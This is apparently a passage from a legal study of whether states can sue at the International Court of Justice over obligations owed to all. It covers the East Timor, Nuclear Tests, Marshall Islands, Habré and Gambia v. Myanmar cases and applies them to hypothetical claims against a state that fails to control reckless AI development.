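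The evidence now favours the view that a duty can be owed to all without being a peremptory norm. Simma's difficulty in finding an example was a reasonable objection in 1994, but courts have since supplied some. In the 2011 law of the sea opinion and the 2025 climate opinion, judges treated certain environmental duties as owed to all without basing that conclusion on a peremptory norm. A state that wanted to add duties concerning AI would still have to make the case for them.

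### A duty to all does not give the Court jurisdiction

The Court had jurisdiction over the case Ethiopia and Liberia brought, but held that they had no right to enforce. In the *East Timor* case, Portugal's problem was jurisdiction. Portugal was formally the administering power of East Timor, its former colony, which Indonesia controlled by force. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia about the Timor Gap, an area of seabed between Australia and East Timor. Portugal sued Australia for violating the right of the East Timorese to self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political future. It could not sue Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

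In 1995 the Court agreed that the right to self-determination had an *erga omnes* character, but it refused to decide the case because it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia had acted lawfully before it could judge Australia's conduct. In a 1954 case about gold removed from Rome, it had held that it could not make such a ruling about an absent state without that state's consent. Portugal argued that Australia had to respect a right of this kind whatever Indonesia had done. The Court answered that an obligation's *erga omnes* character was separate from consent to jurisdiction. As Zaręba points out, the Court neither confirmed nor denied that Portugal had a legal interest of the kind described in 1970.

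The same obstacle could arise over AI. Suppose another country supplies computer chips to State A's program, and the supplier has accepted the Court's jurisdiction but A has not. State D might try to sue the supplier for assisting A's breach. The Court would probably decline to hear the case, since it could not find against the supplier without first finding that A had broken the law.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo was directly affected when it sued Rwanda in 2002 over the conduct of Rwandan forces on Congolese territory. Its accusations included genocide. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention but had opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the Court. In 2006 the Court accepted that the ban on genocide was peremptory and created obligations *erga omnes*, but still found that it had no jurisdiction. Asada notes that the Court confirmed the need for a jurisdictional basis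 again in 2024, in a case between Azerbaijan and Armenia. An accusation of reckless AI development cannot replace a government's consent to jurisdiction, since even an accusation of genocide cannot.

A state that cannot sue still holds the underlying right. In *Barcelona Traction*, one explanation for Canada's silence was that it had no way to bring Spain before the Court. The judges replied that litigation was only one means of pursuing a claim and that Canada could have gone on using others.

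The Institute of International Law, a private association of leading scholars and practitioners, tried to state how duties to all and the consent of states fit together in its resolution *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law* (2005), adopted in Kraków with Giorgio Gaja of Italy as rapporteur. Under Article 3, a state to which an obligation *erga omnes* is owed has standing to bring a claim against a state accused of breaching it, before the International Court of Justice or another international court, if there is a "jurisdictional link" between the two states.

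The resolution does not bind any government, and in 2005 it went further than the Court, which had not yet upheld such a claim. But it addressed standing in court, which the International Law Commission's Article 48 does not expressly mention. Under Article 3 of the resolution, State D would have to show that A owed the duty to all states, and find a treaty clause or declaration by which A had accepted the court's jurisdiction. D would not have to show that A's program had harmed it or endangered it more than others.

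## Nuclear testing and disarmament cases: claims about a danger shared by all

In 1970 the International Court of Justice recognized that every state has a legal interest in certain duties, but it did not say whether a state could sue over a danger it merely shared with everyone else. Pacific countries have since brought two sets of cases that raised the issue, the first about French nuclear tests and the second about nuclear powers' failure to disarm. The Court ended both without deciding that question, but the pleadings and dissenting opinions show how a state can frame such a claim.

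### Australia's three complaints about French tests

Between 1966 and 1972 France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the main site was Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. A UN scientific committee had recorded that atmospheric tests spread measurable amounts of radioactive matter throughout the world, in varying degrees. Australia and New Zealand each sued France on 9 May 1973.

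France refused to take part. It had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1966, and it said that the Court was "manifestly not competent" to hear the case. Australia relied mainly on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which both countries had joined in 1931.

The International Court of Justice's 1973 interim order in the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* lists Australia's three complaints. Under the tests later set out in the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, Australia would be an injured state for some of these complaints but not for others.

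Australia's most conventional complaint was that fallout on its soil and in its airspace violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. Every state owes every other state a separate duty to respect its territory. Under Article 42, a country that receives fallout is therefore probably injured even if the same cloud crosses twenty other countries, and it does not have to show that it was affected differently from them.

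Even as an injured state in this sense, Australia could still have lost, because it and France disagreed about whether fallout was unlawful without proof of harm. France noted that Australia's own radiation advisers had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger public health. It argued that the tests broke no rule without proven damage, and it could not see what rule set a permitted level of radiation. Australia replied that the mere arrival of fallout was a trespass.

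Australia also complained that France had interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas and polluted the ocean. All maritime states share the freedom of the high seas. A country whose ships had to sail around the test zone might count as specially affected, while a country that objected only to pollution of the open ocean would be a non-injured state under Article 48. Australia claimed to be in both positions, arguing that any state could defend the freedom of the seas and that its location gave it a special interest in shipping, flying and fishing in the South Pacific.

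Australia's broadest complaint was that it had a right, "in common with other States and their peoples", to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country. It argued that customary law now banned such tests, citing the 1963 Moscow test ban treaty, which 106 states had joined, as well as diplomatic protests and growing public opposition. If the ban existed, a distant country with no detectable fallout would have had the same complaint as Australia. Both would have been non-injured states, unless the ban was an interdependent obligation, which each state performs only because the others do.

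Australia had itself helped with atmospheric tests in the Pacific before 1963, but it argued that the law had changed since then.

### The interim order of 1973

On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice ruled by eight votes to six that France should not hold nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case was pending. New Zealand obtained a similar order the same day by the same vote, according to the American lawyer William Bishop's digest of the case.

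An interim order is meant to prevent irreparable harm to rights that the Court may later uphold. The judges said only that the evidence did not rule out that Australia might prove irreparable damage from the fallout, and did not find that it had harmed anyone. They saw no need to protect the other rights that Australia claimed, so France could have obeyed the order by testing only when all the fallout would land outside Australia.

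The Court's order dealt with urgency and left the question of standing for later. It did not reject the complaints about the high seas and the general ban, and said that one could not assume in advance that Australia would be unable to establish a legal interest in them.

Even so, measurable fallout helped Australia's claim. The tests spread radioactive matter across the southern hemisphere, but Australia said that scientists could detect it in food and in people's bodies, so Australia could present part of a shared danger as a wrong done to itself. An AI system that has not escaped leaves no such trace abroad. In the earlier example, State B could point to damage a previous system had done there, but State D would have nothing to measure.

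France held further tests in July and August 1973 and again from June to September 1974. Australia reported new fallout and accused France of a "clear and deliberate breach" of the order.

### France's promise to the international community

On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that these atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". The president told a press conference on 25 July that the current round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said, without the embassy's qualification, that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

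On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice held that these statements were legally binding on France. A state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration, oral or written, if it makes the declaration publicly and intends to be bound. The declaration is binding even if the state receives nothing in return and no other state accepts it or replies to it. The Court derived this rule from the principle of good faith, and added that interested states "are entitled to require that the obligation thus created be respected".

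Intention is the hardest part of the test. The Court said that it should restrictively interpret statements that limit a state's freedom of action, but it interpreted the French statements generously. France had never acknowledged a legal duty to stop and still maintained that its tests were lawful. Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, had told the Senate that a plan to test underground fell far short of a commitment to end atmospheric tests. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* also warned that not every statement of intention is a promise. The majority answered that the president spoke for France, and that France must have expected other states to rely on what he said.

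The Court said that France had given its undertaking to the international community. France's duty arose because its leaders had addressed the whole world, whereas in 1970 the Court had based duties to all states on the importance of the rights involved. A state could therefore owe all others a duty about a dangerous technology even if customary law imposed none. A government's public promise to control an AI system could create such a duty if the government intended to be bound.

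The judges did not explain what other states could do if France broke its promise. The promise could be a single obligation to the international community, which non-injured states could invoke under Article 48, or a separate promise to each state, in which case a breach would injure them all. The first interpretation fits the Court's words better, and it avoids giving every state a right to take countermeasures when one state breaks a promise its president made at a press conference.

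A state is also bound only by what it promised. In 1995 France resumed underground testing at Mururoa, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the matter. The Court ruled by 12 votes to three that it could not proceed with the request, according to The Independent. The 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

### The dissenting judges on claims in the common interest

The Court found that France had bound itself to stop the tests, and held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim therefore no longer had any object. Australia had wanted the tests to end, so in the majority's view the dispute had disappeared. The Court had asked for arguments on its jurisdiction and on whether Australia had a legal interest in its complaints, but it decided neither issue. Sir Garfield Barwick, Australia's chief justice and its chosen judge in the case, pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion of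 Judge Sir Garfield Barwick* that the judgment rested neither on a lack of jurisdiction nor on the inadmissibility of the claim.

Four other judges argued in the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga* (1974) that the majority had rewritten Australia's claim. Australia had mainly wanted a declaration that the tests were unlawful. A promise about the future did not settle whether the tests of 1973 and 1974 had been lawful, and Australia might later have sought compensation for them. Australia also could not sue again, because France had by then withdrawn from the 1928 treaty.

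These four judges also thought Australia's legal interest in defending its own territory was self-evident. On the high seas complaint, they noted that states have individual as well as common rights, and they found it hard to see how the Court could stop Australia from even arguing the point.

On the general ban, they said that the Court would have to decide whether customary law prohibited atmospheric tests and, if so, whether the rule gave each state a right to enforce it. They accepted that lawyers disagreed about whether any state could sue in the public interest, but thought the Court's 1970 remarks on duties owed to all states were enough to make the issue "a proper subject of litigation". In their view, the Court could not dismiss such a claim at the outset merely because the claimant had suffered no damage of its own, though they did not say that Australia would have won.

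De Castro would have let only the complaint about fallout on Australian territory proceed. He compared fallout to smoke drifting onto a neighbour's land, a nuisance that Roman law had already prohibited. He also cited the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, in which the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. On the other complaints, he said that Australia had no legal title to speak for the international community, and he thought the Court's 1970 remarks should be treated with caution.

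His argument depended partly on the 1928 treaty, which covered disputes in which the parties "are in conflict as to their respective rights". He took this to mean that Australia needed a right that belonged specifically to it. The joint dissenters thought the same words covered legal disputes generally. Their reading seems more natural, since a right that a state shares with others is still one of its rights.

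### The Marshall Islands' claims against the nuclear powers

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the UN. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. It accused them of failing to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith, a duty the International Court of Justice had recognized in a 1996 advisory opinion.

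Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. China refused to consent, the other five did not formally respond, and those six cases went no further. The United Kingdom was a party to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the duty to negotiate. India and Pakistan were not, so the claims against them depended on customary law.

In its written pleading against Pakistan, the Marshall Islands argued that every state could enforce the disarmament duty because states owed it to the international community as a whole. It conceded that disarmament was not among the Court's 1970 examples of such duties, but said that the list was open and could include an issue on which humanity's survival depended. It also cited "Article 42 or Article 48" of the International Law Commission's articles, without choosing between claiming as an injured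 state under Article 42 and as a non-injured state under Article 48.

The Marshall Islands (2014) described the danger it faced in more detail in its case against India. It cited a study of a war in which India and Pakistan each detonated 50 relatively small nuclear weapons, together about 0.03 per cent of the world's arsenal. Smoke from burning cities would spread around the globe, cool the Earth's surface and damage the ozone layer. The islands have little good farmland and depend on fish and imported food, so their people could starve, "most likely before the rest of the world".

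The Marshall Islands needed that last claim to count as specially affected, since sharing in a worldwide famine would not set it apart. But other island countries that import their food could make much the same claim. Under Article 42, the effect must also come from the breach, which in this case was a failure to negotiate. That failure would harm the islands only if the remaining weapons were later used in a nuclear war.

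The islands' history was more distinctive. BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear weapons policy, notes that the Court accepted that the Marshall Islands had "special reasons for concern" about disarmament. But the United States conducted the tests there, so this history did not show that a breach by India, Pakistan or the United Kingdom had specially affected the islands. Pakistan told the Court that the Marshall Islands "has never suffered any damage caused by Pakistan either directly or indirectly", according to The Express Tribune. This objection was serious for the claim under Article 42 but much less serious for the claim under Article 48, which does not require damage.

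### No dispute, so no ruling on standing

On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham of France broke the tie with his casting vote, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament campaign group, reported votes of nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases.

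The International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if they have a dispute, meaning that they "hold clearly opposite views" about a matter of law or fact. In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Court said that a claimant did not have to protest formally or announce that it intended to sue. But the evidence had to show that the other state was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its views. In principle, the dispute had to exist by the day the claimant filed its case.

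The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. At a UN meeting in September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, its delegation said that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfill their legal obligations". The Court held that neither statement was enough, because the Marshall Islands had not specified what the United Kingdom had done wrong. The International Court of Justice (2016) gave the same reason in the Indian case, although India had attended the Nayarit conference.

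The Marshall Islands also argued that the two countries' votes on UN disarmament resolutions showed that they disagreed. The judges were reluctant to infer a dispute from votes on resolutions that contained many different proposals. The Marshall Islands also could not create a dispute by filing the case.

James Crawford, by then a judge of the Court, objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever rejected a case outright on this ground. He did not think the law required the other state to be aware of the disagreement. In his view, many states were already in a dispute about disarmament, which included a dispute between the Marshall Islands and the United Kingdom. His approach suits shared dangers better, because a country that feels threatened by a group of states will often complain to all of them at once.

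In both sets of cases, the Court required a dispute to exist when a state files its case and to continue until judgment. It found that the dispute over French tests had ended before judgment and that no dispute over disarmament existed when those cases were filed, so it did not have to decide whether a state could sue over a danger to everyone. The judges may never consider a future claimant's good argument for standing, but its opponent could not cite either outcome as a ruling against such claims.

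A government can meet the requirement of a dispute fairly easily if it prepares. State D could send State A a diplomatic note that identified the AI program, the regulation A failed to adopt and the duty A broke. A speech at an AI summit about reckless governments in general would probably not be enough. But a note would also warn A that a case might follow, and A might withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction before D could file. France withdrew from the 1928 treaty in January 1974. The withdrawal came too late to affect the case Australia had already filed, but according to Onyeama and colleagues, it prevented Australia from bringing another.

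## Belgium v. Senegal (2012): a claim without special injury

The International Court of Justice ended the nuclear cases without deciding whether a state can sue over an obligation in which it has no special stake. In 2012 it settled that question for two duties in one treaty, in a case about a former president of Chad.

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until his overthrow in 1990. Victims accused him of large-scale torture, killings and disappearances. Senegal gave him asylum, and in January 2000 seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a complaint against him in Dakar. A judge indicted him, but an appeal court annulled the case in July because Senegalese law did not let the courts try a foreigner for crimes committed abroad against other foreigners.

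Another 21 people complained to a judge in Belgium, and in 2005 Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Habré. A court in Dakar held that he had immunity as a former head of state. According to the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012), Senegal then referred the matter to the African Union, which told it in 2006 to try him "on behalf of Africa". Senegal changed its criminal law in 2007 but said it could not pay for a trial alone. When Belgium sued in February 2009, nine years after the first complaint, Senegal had still not tried him.

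Both countries were parties to the 1984 UN Convention against Torture. Article 6(2) requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to make a preliminary inquiry immediately. Article 7(1) requires the state to submit the case to its prosecuting authorities if it does not extradite the suspect. Belgium asked the Court to order Senegal to prosecute Habré or, failing that, to extradite him to Belgium.

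### Belgium's two grounds for suing

Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. Belgium accepted this but argued that it could sue on two grounds. First, it said it was in a "particular position" because its courts had opened a case and it had asked for Habré's extradition. In the terms of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, this was a claim to be specially affected and therefore injured under Article 42. Second, it argued that any party to the Convention could demand that Senegal perform these duties, whatever the victims' nationality. This was the kind of claim that Article 48 allows a non-injured state to make.

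Belgium raised the second ground late, in answer to a judge's question, as the Russian judge Leonid Skotnikov noted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2012). He suspected that it was a precaution. Belgium had since repealed part of the law that let its courts hear cases regardless of the victims' nationality, so its claim to a special position was open to challenge.

The Court nevertheless accepted the second ground, by fourteen votes to two, and said it therefore did not need to rule on the first. Joan Donoghue, the American judge, agreed in *Declaration of Judge Donoghue* (2012) that the Court did not need to decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction over Habré under the treaty. It therefore remains unsettled whether opening a criminal case and requesting a suspect's extradition is enough to make a state specially affected.

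The Court held that "any State party" could bring such a claim. Belgium had some connections to the case, so a government that had never taken any interest in Habré would have made a clearer test, but the Court did not rely on those connections.

### From a common interest to a right to claim

The reasoning takes up only paragraphs 64 to 70 of the judgment. The International Court of Justice began with the preamble to the Convention, whose stated purpose is to make the struggle against torture more effective throughout the world. It inferred from this that the parties have a common interest in preventing torture and in ensuring that torturers do not go unpunished.

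The judges then turned to the duties in Articles 6(2) and 7(1), which apply to a state when a suspect is on its territory, regardless of who the suspect and the victims are or where the crime took place. All the other parties therefore have an interest in that state's compliance, and the Court concluded that each party owes these duties to all the others. It called them obligations *erga omnes partes* and cited its 1970 remarks in *Barcelona Traction* on the legal interest of all states.

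In paragraph 69 the Court said this common interest implies that each party may make a claim to end another party's breach. It added that if a special interest were required, often no state would be able to sue.

The Court did not say that every provision of the Convention creates duties of this kind. It also addressed only claims to establish a breach and end it. Belgium had not asked for compensation, so the Court did not decide whether a non-injured state can obtain reparation for the victims. The judges unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

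### Duties that cannot be split into pairs of states

The practical argument suggests a second test for obligations owed to a group, alongside the importance of the rights involved. Under this test, which some lawyers already drew from *Barcelona Traction*, the duty must be one that a state cannot perform separately towards each of the other states. Many treaties with dozens of parties fail the test because they are bundles of two-way promises, which Longobardo calls "bilateralisable" because performance or breach affects only one other party.

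Prosecuting Habré would satisfy Senegal's duty towards all the other parties, of which there were about 150, and failing to prosecute him would breach it towards all of them. The duty to protect embassies is different, because Senegal could protect the Belgian embassy in Dakar and neglect the French one.

Senegal called the duty to prosecute "divisible", meaning that only an injured state could raise its breach. It made this argument when disputing whether Belgium could complain of events before Belgium joined the Convention in 1999. The Court did not discuss that term. It replied that Belgium had been entitled to ask for a ruling on Senegal's compliance from the day it became a party, and that the conduct in question began in 2000 anyway.

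The argument is strongest where the state closest to the harm is unlikely to sue. Governments often torture their own citizens, so the victims' home state may well be the one that tortured them. Serge Sur, the judge Senegal had chosen for the case, proposed a narrower rule in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* (2012). He would have let a state demand prosecution only if the crimes took place on its territory or the suspect was its citizen. In Habré's case Chad met both tests. It had helped the Belgian investigators but, according to Sur, only on condition that any trial took place elsewhere. Under his rule a state would still have the right to bring a claim, but it would often not want to.

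When a danger threatens everyone, there may be no state with a special interest in the breach. If State A fails to control an AI company and nothing has yet gone wrong, no country has a victim, a suspect or a crime scene. A rule requiring a special interest would then prevent every state from invoking the breach, whereas in torture cases it would prevent most states from doing so.

Still, a gap in enforcement does not prove that a right exists. Ethiopia and Liberia made a similar argument about South West Africa, and in 1966 the Court answered that it could not invent a right to fill a gap. The judges did not explain in 2012 why they gave the argument more weight. The most likely explanation is that in 1966 the Court had found that South Africa owed the relevant duties only to the League of Nations, while in 2012 it had already found that Senegal owed its duties to every other party. The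 gap then helped to show what followed from a duty owed to Belgium, but it would have been much weaker as the only reason to think Senegal owed Belgium anything.

The test also allows too many claims. A state that reports late to a treaty committee breaches its duty to every party equally, yet few people would want 150 governments to be able to sue over it. The Court avoided this result by relying on shared values and "the protection of the rights involved" as well as on the lack of other claimants. It did not say whether a duty must pass both tests, so a claimant would be wise to show that the duty it invokes does.

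### The objection that an interest is not a right to sue

Xue (2012), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue*, distinguished an interest in other parties' compliance from standing to bring them before the Court. She accepted that all the parties had the interest, but thought that to sue, a state had to show that another party had breached an obligation owed to it and that the breach specially affected it, as Article 42 requires. She also argued that the Court had misused its 1970 remarks, which in her view concerned the substance of states' duties and did not change the rules on standing.

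Skotnikov made much the same distinction, although he voted to let the case proceed because he considered Belgium an injured state. He agreed that many treaties contain indivisible obligations owed to every party, but he did not see why every party could therefore sue over them. He also complained that the majority had quoted the preamble instead of interpreting the treaty.

This is a fair criticism of how little the Court wrote. An interest is different from a right to sue, and paragraph 69 relies on the word "implies" to get from one to the other. But the Court's argument included an intermediate step, that each party owes the duties to every other party. If that is correct, Belgium met Xue's demand for an obligation owed to it. Her further requirement of special effect comes from Article 42, and she did not deal with Article 48. Urs (2021) reports in *Obligations erga omnes and the question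 of standing before the International Court* that Crawford considered the decision "firmly in line with" Article 48.

Skotnikov quoted a passage from the International Law Commission's commentary saying that a state needs a specific right of action or must be an injured state. But that passage is about a state that invokes responsibility "on its own account", whereas a state claiming under Article 48 acts for a common interest.

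The dissenters' arguments from the text of the Convention are harder to answer. A state can opt out of the clause that sends disputes to the Court. Under Article 21, one party can complain about another to the Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the treaty, but only if both have accepted this procedure. Xue, Skotnikov and Sur asked why states would have made these procedures optional if they had meant to let every party enforce the treaty. Skotnikov contrasted this treaty with the European Convention on Human Rights, which expressly allows any party to bring a case. If a court could read the same right into a treaty that does not mention it, he said, it would make no difference whether the drafters had included it.

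Asada replies that the Court in effect already dealt with the opt-outs in *East Timor*, where it separated the character of an obligation from consent to jurisdiction. A state that opts out prevents the Court from hearing any claim against it, including one by an injured state, and nobody infers from this that injured states have no rights. This seems a good answer on the opt-outs, but it is a weaker answer to the comparison with the European Convention, because a drafter who wanted every party to be able to sue could easily have said so.

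Xue also argued that no further enforcement was needed because the Committee already looked after the common interest. The history of the case counts against this argument. In May 2006, on a complaint by Habré's accusers, the Committee found that Senegal had violated the Convention and gave it 90 days to report what it had done in response. Six years later there had been no trial. Skotnikov himself remarked that states had never used the procedures in human rights treaties for complaining about one another.

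Sur took that lack of practice as evidence against the Court's reading. The Convention had been in force for 25 years, and he knew of no party that had demanded a prosecution merely because it was a party. Belgium had not done so when it joined in 1999, although it was well known where Habré was living. Sur wrote that the majority had produced the obligation "like a rabbit from a magician's hat". States have many reasons for not using a right, such as cost and the wish to stay on good terms with the other government, so their silence does not prove that they lacked one, but it left the Court with little practice to support its reading.

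Other replies concern the consequences of denying standing. Urs agrees with Christian Tams that obligations owed to all would have only rhetorical value if no state could sue over them. That goes a little too far, because a state could still present a claim through diplomatic channels. Crawford's argument, which opens Longobardo's article, seems stronger. Crawford thought it better to let states defend global values in court than to leave them only other means, such as countermeasures.

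The Court has not departed from its 2012 ruling for treaty obligations of this kind, and it later applied the same reasoning to genocide. Asada considers the point settled in practice. He notes that Xue herself accepted the standing of a non-injured state in 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel under the Genocide Convention.

### Why the claims under customary law failed

Belgium had also asked the International Court of Justice to find that Senegal had breached customary law by not prosecuting Habré for crimes against humanity, and it later added war crimes and genocide. The Court held by fourteen votes to two that it had no jurisdiction over these claims, because the two countries had no dispute about them when Belgium filed its case.

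The Court based this finding on the diplomatic correspondence. Belgium's 2005 arrest warrant listed genocide and war crimes, but Belgium did not claim in the warrant or the extradition request that Senegal had a duty to try Habré for them. In their letters, the two governments discussed only their obligations under the Torture Convention. Even in its note of December 2008, two months before it sued, Belgium referred only to the Convention. Senegal therefore had no reason to take a position on customary law.

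Sur suspected another motive. He thought there was clearly no customary duty to prosecute or extradite, and that the majority wanted to avoid saying so in case one developed later. The Court did not decide whether there was such a duty or whether a non-injured state could sue over it.

Much of the reasoning in the Habré case depended on a treaty. The judges found the common interest in its preamble, the states entitled to claim were its parties, and its disputes clause gave the court jurisdiction. This matters for AI because the duty to prevent transboundary harm is customary. A state relying on custom alone would have to prove the common interest from what governments do and say, and find the respondent's consent to jurisdiction elsewhere.

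A state also cannot assume that a grave prohibition creates every related duty. The Court described the ban on torture as customary and peremptory, but held that Senegal's treaty duty to prosecute covered only acts committed after the Convention took effect for Senegal in June 1987. By the same logic, a customary rule against causing serious harm abroad would not automatically include a duty to inspect AI laboratories.

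There are still good reasons to extend the 2012 ruling to customary law. The 1970 remarks were about duties to the whole international community, and Article 48(1)(b) lets any state invoke them without a treaty. The worry that nobody could otherwise claim is also at least as great under custom. But the ruling itself was not a decision on customary law. Asada says only that the law seems to allow public interest litigation "at least" for obligations *erga omnes partes*.

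If State D wants to rely on both a treaty and customary law, its diplomatic note to State A should cite both. If the note cited only an AI treaty, the Court could lack jurisdiction over the claim under customary law, even if both claims concerned the same laboratory.

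## The Gambia v. Myanmar (2019 to 2026): a distant state sues and wins

Belgium had already opened a criminal case against Hissène Habré when it sued Senegal. The Gambia, a small West African country more than 11,000 kilometres from Myanmar, had no such connection to the people on whose behalf it sued Myanmar in 2019. It won in 2026, and the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to make reparation to those people.

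The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine, a state in western Myanmar. The government has long refused most of them citizenship. In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine. According to The Irish Times' *Myanmar committed acts of genocide against Rohingya minority, top UN court rules* (2026), the military's campaign of 2016 and 2017 forced more than 700,000 people to flee to Bangladesh.

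On 11 November 2019 The Gambia, backed by the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sued Myanmar under the 1948 Genocide Convention. The Gambia was the first non-injured state to bring a case under that treaty, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. It asked the Court to declare that Myanmar had broken the Convention and must stop. Progressive Voice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2025) notes that it also sought reparation in the interest of the victims from the start.

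In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide, preserve evidence and report regularly while the case continued. A year later Myanmar raised four objections. Less than two weeks later, the army overthrew the civilian government, replaced Aung San Suu Kyi as the country's representative before the Court and maintained the objections.

In July 2022, the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected three of Myanmar's objections (*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2022). Myanmar had argued that The Gambia was only a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot sue because only states can be parties before the Court. The judges replied that The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights, and that an organization's support did not change this. They also found Myanmar's reservation to Article VIII irrelevant because that article, which lets parties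 ask UN bodies to act against genocide, does not govern access to the Court.

The Court also rejected Myanmar's claim that no dispute existed, the same objection that had defeated the Marshall Islands in 2016. The Gambia had spoken about the Rohingya at the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019 without mentioning the Genocide Convention, but the Court said that The Gambia did not have to name the treaty. On 11 October 2019, The Gambia had also sent Myanmar a diplomatic note that stated its position in legal terms. Myanmar did not reply, and the judges treated its silence as further evidence that it rejected the claims. The Gambia filed its case one month after sending the note, so a government that prepares in this way does not need to wait long before suing.

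### Myanmar's argument about injury and Bangladesh

Myanmar's remaining objection was that The Gambia lacked standing. It argued that only an injured state, meaning one that the wrongful act had adversely affected, could bring a case. Myanmar said that even if a non-injured party to the Convention could invoke another party's responsibility, that would not necessarily entitle it to sue. Judge Xue Hanqin had drawn much the same distinction in the Habré case.

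Myanmar argued that the Habré judgment should be limited to the facts of that case. Belgium had considered itself specially affected, and the Torture Convention provides for universal jurisdiction, which allows a country to try suspects even if it has no link to the crime. The Genocide Convention, by contrast, requires only the state where the genocide took place to hold trials.

Myanmar also relied on the rule that a state can normally claim for harm to private persons only if they are its nationals. No Rohingya victim was Gambian. The Gambia answered that this rule would make the Convention a "dead letter", because a government is likely to commit genocide against its own nationals or against people it has stripped of their nationality.

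Myanmar also argued that a non-injured state's right to sue, if it existed, depended on the right of the specially affected state. Myanmar called Bangladesh, which borders it and had received so many of the refugees, "the most natural State" to bring the case. But Bangladesh had made a reservation to Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the Court. Under the reservation, a case involving Bangladesh can go ahead only if every party to the dispute consents. In Myanmar's view, the reservation barred both Bangladesh and any less affected state from suing.

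Myanmar added that a distant state should not override an affected neighbour's decision about how to protect its own interests. This objection has some force because Bangladesh had to deal with Myanmar over the return of the refugees, and another country's lawsuit could have made those talks harder. But the argument works only if the claim belonged to Bangladesh. Bangladesh could complain about the burden of sheltering refugees, while The Gambia was complaining about the treatment of the Rohingya themselves, and Bangladesh had no authority to waive that complaint for everyone else. The Gambia also pointed out that the Court's jurisdiction depended on the consent of the two states in the case, neither of which had made a reservation to Article IX.

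### Why the Court let The Gambia sue

The Court rejected this objection by fifteen votes to one, without deciding whether The Gambia was an injured state. The two governments had used terms such as "specially affected" and "directly injured" differently, and The Gambia had argued that a breach of the Convention injures every party, but the Court saw no need to resolve these questions. It returned to its 1951 advisory opinion on the Convention, where it had said that the parties to such a treaty "do not have any interests of their own" but share a common interest in its purpose.

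The International Court of Justice inferred from that common interest, as it had in the Habré case in 2012, that each party owes its duties to all the others. Any party may therefore invoke a breach, including by suing, without having to show a special interest. The Court repeated its 2012 point that if a special interest were required, there might be no state able to sue. It also concluded that Myanmar's distinction between invoking responsibility and having standing had "no basis in law". It had hardly discussed that distinction in 2012.

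The nationality rule did not help Myanmar either, because it applies to diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim for its own citizens. The Gambia's right to sue came from the common interest of all parties to the Genocide Convention. The Court also observed that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state.

The judges acknowledged the large influx of refugees into Bangladesh but held that it did not affect any other party's right to assert the common interest. They therefore did not consider Bangladesh's reservation. They also did not say whether Bangladesh was specially affected under Article 42, so the judgment sets no precedent on that point.

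The ruling still answers part of a question that Asada later raised, whether other states may act when the injured state does not. Under this treaty at least, they may. In the AI example, C and D could complain even if State B did not complain about the damage it had suffered, provided A owed them a duty of this kind. The Court did not say what would happen if the affected state had already settled with the wrongdoer.

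Xue cast the only vote against, and in her dissent she maintained her view from the Habré case. Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar had chosen for the case, voted with the majority and attached a declaration. Xue's position has become hard to defend as a description of the law, since no other judge in the case shared it and she later accepted South Africa's standing against Israel.

### The judgment of 19 November 2026

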